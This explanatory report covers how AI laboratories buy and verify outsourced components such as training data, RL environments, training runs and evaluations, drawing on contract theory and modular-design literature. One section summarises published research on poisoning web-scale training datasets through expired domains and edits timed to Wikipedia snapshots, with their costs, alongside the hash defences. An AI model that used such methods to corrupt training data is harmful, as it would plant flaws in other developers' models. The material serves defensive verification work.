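# Verifying the outputs of separately contracted parts of AI development

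## Which parts of AI development are bought from outside

A frontier AI model is a large neural network, among the most capable of its time, built in a series of stages. The companies that build these models, usually called laboratories, buy much of what goes into them, including text, automatically marked practice tasks, the time of doctors and programmers, computing, and outside tests. A component is a part that one supplier delivers under its own contract. The buyer has to decide which components to order and then judge whether each one matches its contract. This can be hard because inspection misses much of what matters about a dataset or a trained model.

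*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) recounts that single organisations, often single researchers, used to build a predictive model from end to end. Data labelling was among the first jobs they outsourced, to services such as Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and parts of training followed. After 2022 many businesses stopped training their own models and instead adapted a general-purpose model from another firm. The laboratories that build these general-purpose models also have suppliers.

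### The stages, in order

All the training stages work on the same object, a very large file of numbers called weights. A neural network passes information through layers of connected nodes, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights so that the network makes fewer mistakes. Most laboratories publish little about how they do this, but *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents a family of six open models from start to finish. The largest has about 379 billion weights, which fill 758 gigabytes.

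A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, typically a word or a piece of one. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment in training. Each stage starts from the checkpoint the previous stage produced, so checkpoints are natural points for one firm to hand work to another. For a smaller open model, the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists separate public checkpoints from after mid-training, after supervised fine-tuning and after later steps, and anyone can continue the work from any of them.

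**Collecting and filtering text.** Developers gather web pages, books, code and images, then remove duplicates and low-quality or harmful material. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. It lists Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), OpenAI's own crawler, private datasets from third parties, user data, text generated by AI models, and data that "OpenAI and our vendors" created. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, has a similar list that also includes commercially licensed datasets and acquired physical texts. Neither company names a private supplier. AIAL, which scores such summaries, complains in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic describes no individual dataset except Common Crawl.

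During **pre-training**, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in this text, which gives it most of its knowledge. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. K2-Horizon's largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens.

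**Mid-training** has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase between pre-training and post-training that uses less data than pre-training, and more specialised data. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens in this stage, partly to extend the length of text that the model can handle at once. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built at the chip maker NVIDIA. Its data is mostly software code and the history of that code, with a small share of agent traces, which are step-by-step records of an AI system using tools to finish a job. The search company Perplexity contributed some of the data as a partner.

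In **supervised fine-tuning**, the model trains on demonstrations, each of which pairs a request with a good response. People write some of these and stronger models generate others. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes the work of hired experts, who write complex prompts, evaluate a model's reasoning and grade its answers.

In **reinforcement learning (RL)**, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Barber and Denain, writing with the research institute Epoch AI, define the environment as the actions open to the model and the surroundings that determine their effects, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program. A task is an instruction plus a grader. For example, the instruction might be to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader might be a program that compares the result with a reference solution.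 One such environment can have hundreds of tasks. RL needs several attempts at the same task with different scores, whereas fine-tuning can use a single good example.

These last two stages can come in either order. The K2 Team trained five specialist copies of its largest model by RL, merged their weights into one model, and then did the final fine-tuning.

**Evaluation and hosting.** Evaluation means testing the model on tasks and questions. It happens throughout development, to catch any stage that has damaged the model's earlier abilities, and again before release. Hosting means keeping the finished weights on servers and answering requests over a network. Customers of a hosted model usually don't hold the weights at any point. OpenAI's developer page for *GPT-6 Astra* offers "snapshots", which let a customer stay on one version.

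### Suppliers and deliverables

Much of the detail on who sells what comes from Barber and Denain's interviews and from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an industry analysis in which many figures are the analysts' own estimates.

| Stage | What a supplier delivers | Who sells it in 2026 | What laboratories tend to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and filtering text | Licensed text and images, private databases | Rightsholders, database owners, data intermediaries | Crawlers, filtering, text generated by their own models |
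| Pre-training | Time on specialised chips | Cloud and specialised computing companies | Choice of data and settings; some own the chips as well |
| Mid-training | Agent traces and other specialised data | Partner firms; environment makers, indirectly, through logs of earlier runs | The data mix and the run |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations, corrections, expert gradings; sometimes fine-tuning as a service | Human-data firms such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing | Demonstrations from their own models; a growing share of the hiring of experts |
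| Reinforcement learning | Environments, tasks, graders, scoring guides | More than 35 start-ups, the human-data firms, makers of the software being copied | Some environment building, especially for AI research; the run |
| Evaluation | Test sets, expert gradings, assessments | Human-data firms such as Mercor and Scale AI, among others | Routine tests during training |
| Hosting | Answers from a model on the seller's machines, or the machines alone | Model developers, cloud companies | The weights, if the model is closed |

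The last column is the least certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about how most advanced models are developed, and what a laboratory does for itself leaves fewer traces than what it buys. Sources of computing are easier to identify. A copy of Anthropic's Transparency Hub on another site lists Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as sources for Claude Opus 4.7.

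Every row involves software from outside. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running an AI system and found that it depended on 11,508 further packages. No laboratory is strictly self-sufficient, even if it produces all its own data.

Sellers are also moving into each other's lines of business. Mercor began as a hiring platform and then supplied experts to laboratories. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, which builds training environments, as Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*. By November it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). A buyer may soon be able to buy the experts, the tasks and the evaluation from one company, which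 is convenient but means the seller would be evaluating its own work.

### The market for RL environments

Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at environment start-ups, newer laboratories and frontier laboratories, and found that contracts often run to six or seven figures in dollars per quarter. One founder put them at seven figures or more, and a researcher at one of the newer laboratories had seen $300,000 to $500,000. The total depends heavily on the number of tasks, which cost a few hundred to a couple of thousand dollars each. In China, single orders of one million to tens of millions of yuan have become normal for data firms, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026).

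Nobody outside the largest buyers knows their total spending. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. The investment firm Wing VC, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, estimated Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and expected it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. The two figures do not strictly conflict, because the first is an amount under discussion and the second is an estimate of actual spending. But the second comes from an investor in the sector, and neither is audited.

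Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as a shared one. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the same multiple as an upper bound and describes the resale that exclusivity is meant to prevent. Once a vendor has built an environment, selling it again costs almost nothing, and Chinese laboratories have reportedly bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because those products were already proven. An exclusive buyer is paying, in part, for the sales that the vendor gives up. If lost sales explained the whole premium, a multiple of four or five would mean three or four lost customers, but Kourabi and Patel say that almost all of these start-ups have only one to three customers in total. Some of the premium therefore probably pays for secrecy. That secrecy is limited, because a vendor that may not resell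 an environment still knows which mistakes to avoid in the next one.

Laboratories also do the work in-house for secrecy. One founder spoke of "substantially more in-housing" as laboratories build up their own data teams. Barber and Denain list the motives as saving the vendor's margin, keeping training priorities confidential, and using expertise the laboratory already has, most obviously in AI research. Scale AI had been one of the largest data contractors, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024, before Meta absorbed most of it. Several laboratories then largely stopped buying from Scale. According to Kourabi and Patel, they did so to keep Meta from seeing which data they wanted most.

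Laboratories buy in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment firms, often as their first customer, and hopes that competition among them will push prices down. Managing so many firms adds overhead. They believe that OpenAI uses fewer vendors, spends more on data overall and is building its own team of human experts. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams make many of the buying decisions.

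Sellers can depend heavily on companies that build foundation models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays The Information's report that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from such companies. Environment makers told Barber and Denain that they often cannot tell whether a customer uses a product for RL or to generate demonstrations for fine-tuning, and a product that suits one use may not suit the other. Buyers have also become stricter. 虎嗅网 describes Chinese model makers that now calculate the return on a purchase, train with and without the new data to see whether it helped, and blacklist suppliers of messy data.

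### Three kinds of check

An *output check* tests what the supplier delivered without examining how it was made. For example, the buyer of a fine-tuned model can ask it several hundred questions that the supplier has never seen and count the correct answers.

A *process check* tests whether the supplier did the work as specified. Free-range eggs look like any others, so an inspector visits the farm. A buyer of a training run can take two neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training steps from the first and compare the result with the second. The need for this check is easy to miss because a file of weights comes with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, which can be mistaken for proof that the work was done as promised. A matching hash shows that the file that arrived is the one the supplier sent. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, training does not reproduce bit for bit,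 so the hash cannot show whether the supplier followed the promised procedure.

An *acceptance test* is any check the buyer runs before accepting and paying, whether on output, process or both. For example, a home buyer walks through the finished house with a list of defects before releasing the last payment. Kourabi and Patel describe a well-known rule for coding tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks taken from public code. Each task asks for a repair to a piece of software and comes with tests and a known solution. The task is valid only if at least one test fails before the solution is applied and every test passes afterward. A machine applies the rule without anyone reading the code. The rule and some earlier filters reduced about 450,000 candidate code changes to 21,336 tasks.

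That rule is useful because it is cheap next to the work of finding and fixing the bug. In general, suppose the buyer could do a job reliably in-house at cost *r*, the supplier charges *p*, and the check costs *v*. With probability *q* the buyer ends up with a bad delivery that passed the check, at a loss of *L*. Buying makes sense if

*p + v + qL < r*.

When *v* alone reaches *r*, no price above zero satisfies this condition, because the buyer has spent as much on checking as it would have spent doing the work itself and must still pay the supplier. A buyer that lacks the experts or the chips has a very high *r*, so it can afford a more expensive check, but *v* must still be below *r*.

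Some components are close to that limit. Singhal and colleagues tested whether mid-training had improved a model. Quick measurements on the mid-trained checkpoint went up, but they did not track the results after later training closely enough to guide decisions. So the team fine-tuned the models with and without mid-training in the same way and compared the results. In their first experiment, the mid-training and each full fine-tuning run took 100 billion tokens. The check therefore used about twice as many tokens as the work it was checking, although a buyer would need one of the two runs anyway. Shorter fine-tuning, at 33 billion tokens, mostly agreed with the full runs about which model was better. But on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks on which the team found scores noisy, the mid-trained model trailed by 2.0 points after short fine-tuning and led by 2.2 after the full run.

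If an outside firm had sold that mid-training, with payment due on delivery of the checkpoint, the quick measurements would have made a convenient acceptance test, and the checkpoint would have passed. The buyer would have learned whether they had a better model only after another stage of training, perhaps at another supplier. The same difficulty can arise for a dataset, a set of tasks or a hosted model, and any decision to contract out depends on when a part that passes its own test gives the buyer what they paid for.

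## Deciding which parts can be contracted separately

A buyer can put four questions to any proposed cut, meaning any point where one firm's work would stop and another's begin.

1. Can the buyer specify the output in advance?
2. Can the buyer test it for less than it costs to make?
3. Does its value hold when other components change?
4. Can the buyer trace a later failure to it?

If all four answers are yes, a supplier can deliver the part under its own contract, and an ordinary acceptance test is enough. If the first answer is no, the buyer is hiring people's time, however the contract is worded. If the second is no, the buyer should check the supplier's process or do the work in-house. If the third is no, the buyer should settle the neighbouring components before ordering the part, or order them together from one firm. If the fourth is no, a buyer who ties payment to the final model's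 performance will sometimes reward or penalise the wrong supplier.

The questions draw on half a century of writing about how to divide complex systems, most of it about software and manufactured goods.

### Where the questions come from

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) compares two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so when he answers the phone he loses only his work on the unfinished subassembly. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. Checkpoints give AI developers some of Hora's advantage, because a failed fine-tuning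 run leaves the pre-trained model intact.

Simon calls a system *nearly decomposable* when the interactions between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside each part. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. In a table of the rates at which heat flows between cubicles per degree of temperature difference, sorted by room, the large rates form square blocks along the diagonal, and every rate outside the blocks is below some small limit. The temperature evens out within hours inside each room but takes days to even out across the building.

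In the short run, each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. This helps a buyer, because a supplier may need only a few summary facts about the rest of the system. But an acceptance test on delivery day covers only the short run, when rooms look independent even if heat is leaking through the walls, which is why the third question is needed. Simon claimed only "relevance" for his theories outside the fields where they arose, and training a model is not heat flow, so the analogy shows what to look for but proves nothing about any particular component.

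*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) divides a small indexing program into modules in two ways. The first follows the flowchart, with one module to read the lines of text, another to rearrange them, another to alphabetise them and another to print them. All of these modules depend on how the computer stores the lines, so changing the storage means rewriting all of them. The second way gives storage to a single module, and the others get characters from it without depending on how it stores them, so the same change affects only that module. Parnas concludes that starting from a flowchart is almost always a mistake. He recommends listing the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and giving each to a module that hides it from the rest.

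The stages of AI training can be drawn as a flowchart, and firms sell components largely by stage. Suppose a developer changes the format in which its model asks to use a tool, such as a search engine. Demonstrations, environments, graders and hosting software may all contain the old format, so their four suppliers would have to revise their work. If one piece of conversion software handles the format, only that software has to change. The format is part of the *interface*, which is everything one component must assume about another to work with it, written down or not.

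A *specification*, the written statement of what a supplier must deliver, can also include unnecessary requirements. Parnas acknowledged this error in his second design, which unnecessarily fixed the order of the rearranged lines and so ruled out programs that would have produced them in alphabetical order from the start. He also quotes a 1970 textbook in which Gauthier and Pont promise well-defined inputs and outputs, independent testing, and errors that engineers can trace to a module. These correspond to the first, second and fourth questions, except that Gauthier and Pont do not ask whether the test is cheap enough to be worth running.

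*Design Rules* (Baldwin and Clark, 2000) describes how designers create such modules deliberately, by finding the dependencies between two parts and settling them early through rules that both sides follow. *Where do transactions come from?* (Baldwin, 2007) gives the example of a car manufacturer that wanted a new plastic for its interiors in 1994. The manufacturer wrote eight requirements, including heat resistance, strength and cost, each with a test and a standard to meet. Chemists and car designers could then work mostly apart. But the manufacturer also needed a "rich, lustrous appearance", which its designers could not define, measure or test. The two firms therefore sent samples back and forth, and nobody counted or paid for that work separately.

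Training data can also have properties that are difficult to specify. For example, a buyer can count medical questions and check their format, but may struggle to write down what makes a question resemble the hard part of a doctor's job.

Baldwin notes that design rules also require detailed knowledge of the dependencies beforehand, and in machine learning that knowledge is scarce. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues state the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and apply it to input data, data selection, sampling methods and learning settings. In a system that combines the predictions of several models, for example, improving one model can make the whole system less accurate if its remaining errors coincide more often with those of the others. Similarly, a model trained on a badly calibrated input has adapted to the fault, so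 silently correcting the input can harm the model.

Their remedy for unstable inputs is to keep using a frozen copy until someone has vetted the new version. This makes it easier to answer yes to the third question, because the neighbouring components stop changing, but the frozen copy becomes outdated. The principle comes from Google engineers' experience with systems built before today's large language models. It gives a buyer reason to suspect coupling, but doesn't establish how much there is in any given case.

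### How suppliers respond to incentives

Contract theory also accounts for the supplier's interests. Even a part with a clean interface can turn out badly if the contract pays for the wrong thing.

**Joint output.** Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studies people who produce something together when nobody can observe each person's effort. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* sets out a formal version in which a team produces output worth *x*, member *i* receives *sᵢ(x)*, and the payments always add up to *x*. If the output rises by one dollar, the members' gains must then add up to one dollar. For every member to work as hard as is efficient, each would have to gain the full dollar, which is impossible with two or more members.

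Suppose a data firm and a training firm split the value of a model equally. Extra checking would cost the data firm $60,000 and add $100,000 to the model's value. The data firm would receive only $50,000 of that, so it would skip the checking.

Holmstrom's solution is to add a principal, here the buyer, who does not have to pay out the full value every time. The buyer can pay both firms in full if the model reaches a target and pay neither if it falls short, so each firm risks its whole fee by cutting corners. However, the buyer may prefer a narrow miss, because it then keeps the money. The arrangement is also a problem for suppliers that dislike risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, points out that Holmstrom's result, which holds when team members are indifferent to risk, does not generally hold when they dislike it. An environment start-up with only one to three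 customers has good reason to dislike this risk, since it could lose a quarter's income over another firm's mistake.

More measurements can help. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, there is almost always an efficient scheme that pays out exactly the value produced if, and only if,

*(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / (n − 1) < m*.

Here *n* is the number of team members, *aᵢ* is the number of separate choices member *i* makes, and *m* is the number of dimensions in which the output varies. With two firms making one choice each, the left side is 2, so the output needs at least three dimensions; with five choices each, it needs at least eleven. A single benchmark score has only one. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, find that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the principal sees only the joint output, which is a reason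 to have few suppliers contribute to any one score.

If one firm supplies data, another runs the training, and both are paid according to how well the final model performs, the theory predicts that both will take too little care. Each firm can also blame the other if the model performs poorly. The fourth question is meant to identify these problems before anyone signs a contract.

**Effort moves to what the buyer measures.** In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed contracts in which one supplier has several tasks and the buyer can measure only some of them. A stronger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. This predicts that a data supplier paid per accepted item will deliver many easy, similar items that pass the acceptance test, and that a training supplier whose bonus depends on a benchmark will aim its training at that benchmark. When the unmeasured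 work matters enough, a flat fee can be better than a bonus.

Paying for more things does not reliably solve this. Baldwin considers a laptop maker that buys disk drives from another firm while both are still designing their products. If the laptop maker pays only for finished drives, the drive maker will skimp on sharing design information, because sharing takes time and earns it nothing. If the laptop maker pays for every exchange of information, it will get exchanges nobody needs. Baldwin recommends an arrangement between these two, preferably supported by a continuing relationship.

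Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny asked in 1997 when a government should run its own prisons and when it should hire a contractor. A contractor keeps the money saved by any cost cut the contract allows, and does not bear the resulting loss of quality if the contract could not describe that quality. Contractors therefore cut costs too much, but they also have a stronger reason than employees to look for improvements. By this argument, in-house work is better when the cost cuts a contract can't prevent would do serious damage and improvements matter little.

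A data supplier might replace practising doctors with cheaper writers whose answers pass the same checks. A firm that runs training might try fewer settings before the main run. In both cases the delivery meets the specification. Baldwin explains that contract theorists distinguish *observable* quality, which buyer and seller can both see, from *verifiable* quality, which an outsider could also confirm. A buyer's researchers may recognise careless data within a week and still have no evidence that would persuade an arbitrator.

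### Measuring coupling

*Coupling* is the degree to which the value or safety of one component depends on choices made in another. For two components, a buyer can measure it with four training runs. Let V₀₀ be the score with the old version of both, V₁₀ the score with only the first component new, V₀₁ the score with only the second new, and V₁₁ the score with both new. The *interaction contrast* is

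V₁₁ − V₁₀ − V₀₁ + V₀₀.

Suppose a buyer is considering new data from one firm and a new training recipe from another, and gets these scores:

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 50 | 51 |
| New data | 52 | 49 |

The data supplier can show a gain of 2 points over the old model's score of 50, and the recipe supplier can show a gain of 1. If the gains added up, the combination would score 53. It scores 49, so the contrast is 49 − 52 − 51 + 50 = −4, and a buyer who accepts both deliveries has paid for a worse model than the old one. The new data adds 2 points with the old recipe but removes 2 with the new one. Neither supplier has failed its own test, because the loss arises only when the two components are combined. The loss falls on the *integrator*, the party that joins the components and is responsible for the whole, unless a contract has assigned it to someone else.

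A contrast is noisier than an ordinary comparison because it combines four scores instead of two. If each score has a standard error of 1 point and the errors are independent, a contrast has a standard error of √4 = 2 points, while an ordinary comparison has a standard error of about 1.4. A contrast of −4 is therefore only two standard errors from zero. To measure a contrast as precisely as an ordinary comparison, a buyer needs twice as many repeats in each of twice as many conditions, or four times as many runs.

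The size of a contrast also depends on the scoring scale. When scores are near a test's maximum, two good components can show a negative contrast because there are few points left to gain. The reversal in the example is more serious. The new data raises the score with one recipe and lowers it with the other, so no rescaling that preserves the order of scores can remove the reversal.

The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of components. With eight components, measuring every pair against the same baseline takes one run with everything old, eight with one new component and 28 with two, or 37 in total. These runs would still miss problems that arise only when three new components are combined. Testing every combination of old and new components takes 2⁸ = 256 runs. At 100 billion tokens per run, the length of the full fine-tuning runs in NVIDIA's mid-training experiment, that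 would use 25.6 trillion tokens, compared with 15.1 trillion for the entire pre-training of K2-Horizon's largest model.

Most buyers would experiment on smaller models first. Sculley and colleagues warn that small-scale results rarely reflect what happens at full scale, so a small contrast in a small-scale experiment is weak evidence that two components are safe to buy separately. A reversal at small scale seems more useful, because it gives the buyer a reason to test that pair again at a larger scale. Beyond that, the buyer has to rely on engineers' judgement about which of the 28 pairs are likely to interact.

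### Two opposite cases

A developer could order an exact copy of a known dataset, or it could order a *data mixture*, the proportions in which it combines web pages, code, books and other sources for training.

| Question | Exact copy of a known dataset | Choice of a data mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Can the buyer specify it? | Yes: the copy must match a published hash | Only its form, a list of percentages; "the best mixture" depends on a model that does not exist yet |
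| Is the test cheaper than the work? | Yes: a computer reads the files once | Often no: the real test is to train models with different mixtures |
| Does its value hold when other components change? | Yes: it remains an exact copy | Often no: a new dataset, filter or training recipe can change which mixture is best |
| Can the buyer trace a later failure to it? | Yes: anyone with the files can repeat the comparison | Rarely: the data, the recipe or the mixture could each be at fault |

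The copy passes because the buyer has already done the difficult part, deciding that the dataset is worth having, and the supplier only has to reproduce it. If the original contains errors or suits the model badly, a perfect copy will too, but the supplier will still have done what it promised. The buyer must get the hash from somewhere other than the supplier.

The mixture is a short list of percentages, and nearly all of its value lies in how it works with everything else. A buyer could still pay an outside specialist to run small experiments and recommend percentages, and could check whether the specialist ran the experiments. But the buyer would be paying for advice and would bear the risk that it was wrong, so it would be a mistake to treat the list as a finished component.

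### Specialised suppliers or one developer

Those who favour dividing the work start from its benefits for design. Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, say that modules make complexity manageable, let teams work in parallel and accommodate an uncertain future. The third benefit resembles a financial option, because a buyer can order several versions of a part, keep the best one and replace it when a better one appears. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* says the value of this option depends on the module's technical potential, the cost of an independent experiment and how visible the module is to the rest of the system. In the classic case, IBM divided the design of its System/360 computer into a core and about 25 modules, partly so that customers could upgrade hardware without rewriting their software.

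Menik and Ramaswamy (2023), in *Towards Modular Machine Learning Solution Development*, make a similar case for machine learning, with a focus on organisations that cannot afford to build a custom model. To rate Spanish product reviews, for instance, a developer can join a translation model to a model that rates the translated text. Others can reuse either model, and a developer who finds a fault has a smaller model to search. This task is small and has an obvious dividing point, which a frontier model may lack.

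Supporters of a single developer reply that designers can't always choose where to divide a system. In *Physical Limits to Modularity*, Whitney (2005) argues that physics often determines where engineers can divide a machine, and that designers of mechanical products, which need much more power to operate, lack the freedom that microchip designers have. Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle. The Innovation Show, a podcast, relays Clark's example of the Chevrolet Vega, a small car that vibrated apart on the test track. Its makers' decades of experience in fitting parts together in big cars no longer applied.

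Baldwin concludes that work with dense, complex and repeated exchanges belongs in a "transaction-free zone", usually inside one firm, where people can help each other without defining and pricing every contribution. Sculley and colleagues likewise recommend putting researchers and engineers on the same teams. They add that a mature system built around general-purpose packages can end up as 95% connecting code, and that building the whole system from scratch may then be cheaper.

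*Modularity and Innovation* (2004) reports that the literature on product design favours modules when flexibility and rapid innovation matter more than overall performance. A laboratory competing to have the best model may care most about overall performance. But the cost of experimenting varies greatly between components. Practice tasks are cheap enough for a buyer to try samples from several vendors and drop the weak ones, while testing another data mixture properly requires another training run. The option to switch is therefore worth much more for tasks than for data mixtures. Laboratories do tend to buy tasks from many firms and choose the mixture themselves, although their wish for secrecy would produce the same pattern.

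## Checking purchased training data

A buyer can read a dataset, unlike a file of weights, but most datasets are too large to read in full. It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks. A computer can first check the identity of every file, and people can then inspect a sample of the items. A training trial comes last because it usually costs the most.

### Identity and origin

With a standard hash function such as SHA-256, changing one character of a file changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. If the buyer has the correct hashes from a trusted source, it can find every altered file without anyone having to read the files.

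Checking purchased data matters most when the supplier delivers a list of web addresses instead of the files. The dataset LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion image addresses with captions, and each user has to download the images. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that whoever controls an address at the time of download controls what the user receives. Domain names expire, and then anyone can buy them. The team looked up the domains in ten such datasets in 2022 and found that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For two of the datasets, $60 would have bought control of 0.01%, which had been enough for some attacks in earlier experiments.

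To prevent this attack, the maintainer can publish a hash of each image as first collected, so that users can discard any image that no longer matches. Six of the ten datasets adopted this remedy after the team contacted their maintainers. It stops the attack completely, but users also lose a lot of harmless data, because resizing or re-encoding an image changes its hash. When the team tested it on Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched. A buyer who kept only matching images would have lost two thirds of the dataset, mostly because of ordinary website maintenance.

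A hash can't show whether the content was already bad when the hash was computed. Carlini and colleagues demonstrate this with Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule. An attacker can edit an article shortly before the snapshot reaches it. Even if a moderator soon undoes the edit, it stays in the snapshot, and everyone who downloads the snapshot gets a poisoned file with a valid hash. The team estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, ignoring defences such as blocking the attacker's account. Relying on hashes also assumes that the maintainer is honest.

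To check where the data came from, the buyer needs a record of each part's source address, collection date, licence and hash. The buyer can then pick some entries at random and contact the rightsholders. A program can confirm that every entry has a licence label, but not that the person who attached the label had the right to do so.

Matching hashes also expose exact duplicates. To find near-duplicates, a program must compare overlapping runs of words. The buyer should include its existing data in this comparison, especially if the supplier sells the same material to several customers. If 30,000 of 100,000 delivered items are copies of data the buyer already has, each new item has cost 43% more than the contract's price per item.

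The same kind of search can find test questions in the training data, which would raise the model's scores without making it more capable. A search for shared runs of, say, 13 words will catch copied questions but miss paraphrases and translations. The buyer should run this search itself, because a supplier that receives the private test questions could leak them into the next delivery.

### Labels and answers made by people

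None of this shows whether a doctor's answer in the dataset is correct. One founder told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while scaling up is the main bottleneck in the business, and that managing experts is harder than finding them.

The simplest check is to plant items whose correct answers the buyer already knows. Suppose a labeller must get at least 18 of 20 planted items right. A labeller with 80% accuracy will still pass about 21% of the time, while one with 95% accuracy will fail about 8% of the time. With 100 planted items and a pass mark of 90, the weaker labeller passes only about 0.6% of the time. The buyer can spread the planted items over several weeks, but they have to look like the rest of the work, and the buyer has to replace them before labellers start sharing the answers.

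Another check is to have two people label the same item independently. Their rate of agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If two labellers each approve 90% of answers at random, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items without reading any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*,

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. Observed agreement of 85% sounds respectable, but here it gives κ = 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A low kappa doesn't say who is wrong, and sometimes the instructions are at fault.

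High agreement can also be a bad sign, because two contractors who paste the question into the same chatbot will tend to agree. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed answers written by a model. The true share of affected studies is probably higher, since 60% of researchers with more than five years' experience reported noticing them. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. The paper also cites an estimate that 30–40% of online workers use language models to produce text.

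Of the 44 researchers, 28 had noticed a typical AI writing style, 28 had noticed suspiciously fast work, and 14 had noticed very similar answers from different workers. Only five had used automatic detectors, which Velutharambath and colleagues consider unreliable, particularly when the text has been paraphrased or written by a person and a model together. Researchers commonly used warnings and attention checks as precautions, and some disabled copy and paste. A determined worker can get around all of these, and a warning may give some workers the idea of using a model.

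These were mostly academics using online marketplaces, so the figures may not carry over to doctors whom a data firm has interviewed and hired. But commercial buyers have the same worry. A researcher at one of the newer laboratories asked Barber and Denain how anyone can make sure that contractors are "not just using LLMs". Checking how contractors produced their answers may work better than running a detector on the text. The buyer can require contractors to write in an editor that records their drafts, or call a few of them and ask them to explain their answers. These checks are worth some effort because the buyer could generate model-written text itself for much less than an expert's fee, and even clean-looking text can pass traits of the model that wrote it to a model trained on it.

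### Paying for honest labels when nobody knows the answer

Some labels, such as a judgement about which of two explanations is clearer, have no answer key. Paying labellers to agree with each other encourages them to hide unusual opinions. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) instead proposes *peer prediction*, which pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's.

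Their example concerns product reviews, but its numbers also apply to answers in a dataset. Suppose half the answers are sound. Honest labellers approve 85% of sound answers and, because flaws are hard to spot, 45% of flawed ones. The probability that a second labeller will approve an answer is then 71% if the first thinks it is sound, and still 54% if the first thinks it is flawed. A bonus for agreement would therefore lead the first labeller to approve the answer in either case.

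The buyer makes this calculation, so the labeller only has to report an opinion. The payment is then based on the logarithm of the probability that the buyer, having seen the first report, gave to what the second labeller actually said. With $2 added to keep the payments positive, the first labeller receives:

| First labeller's report | Second labeller approves | Second labeller rejects |
|---|---|---|
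| Approve | $1.66 | $0.76 |
| Reject | $1.38 | $1.22 |

A labeller who thinks the answer is flawed expects to earn 0.54 × 1.38 + 0.46 × 1.22 = $1.31 by rejecting it and $1.25 by approving it. A labeller who thinks it is sound expects $1.40 by approving it and $1.33 by rejecting it. Honest reports earn more in both cases, but only by a few cents. Miller and colleagues show that the buyer can scale up the payments until the difference makes up for the effort of reading the answer, or exceeds a bribe of known size.

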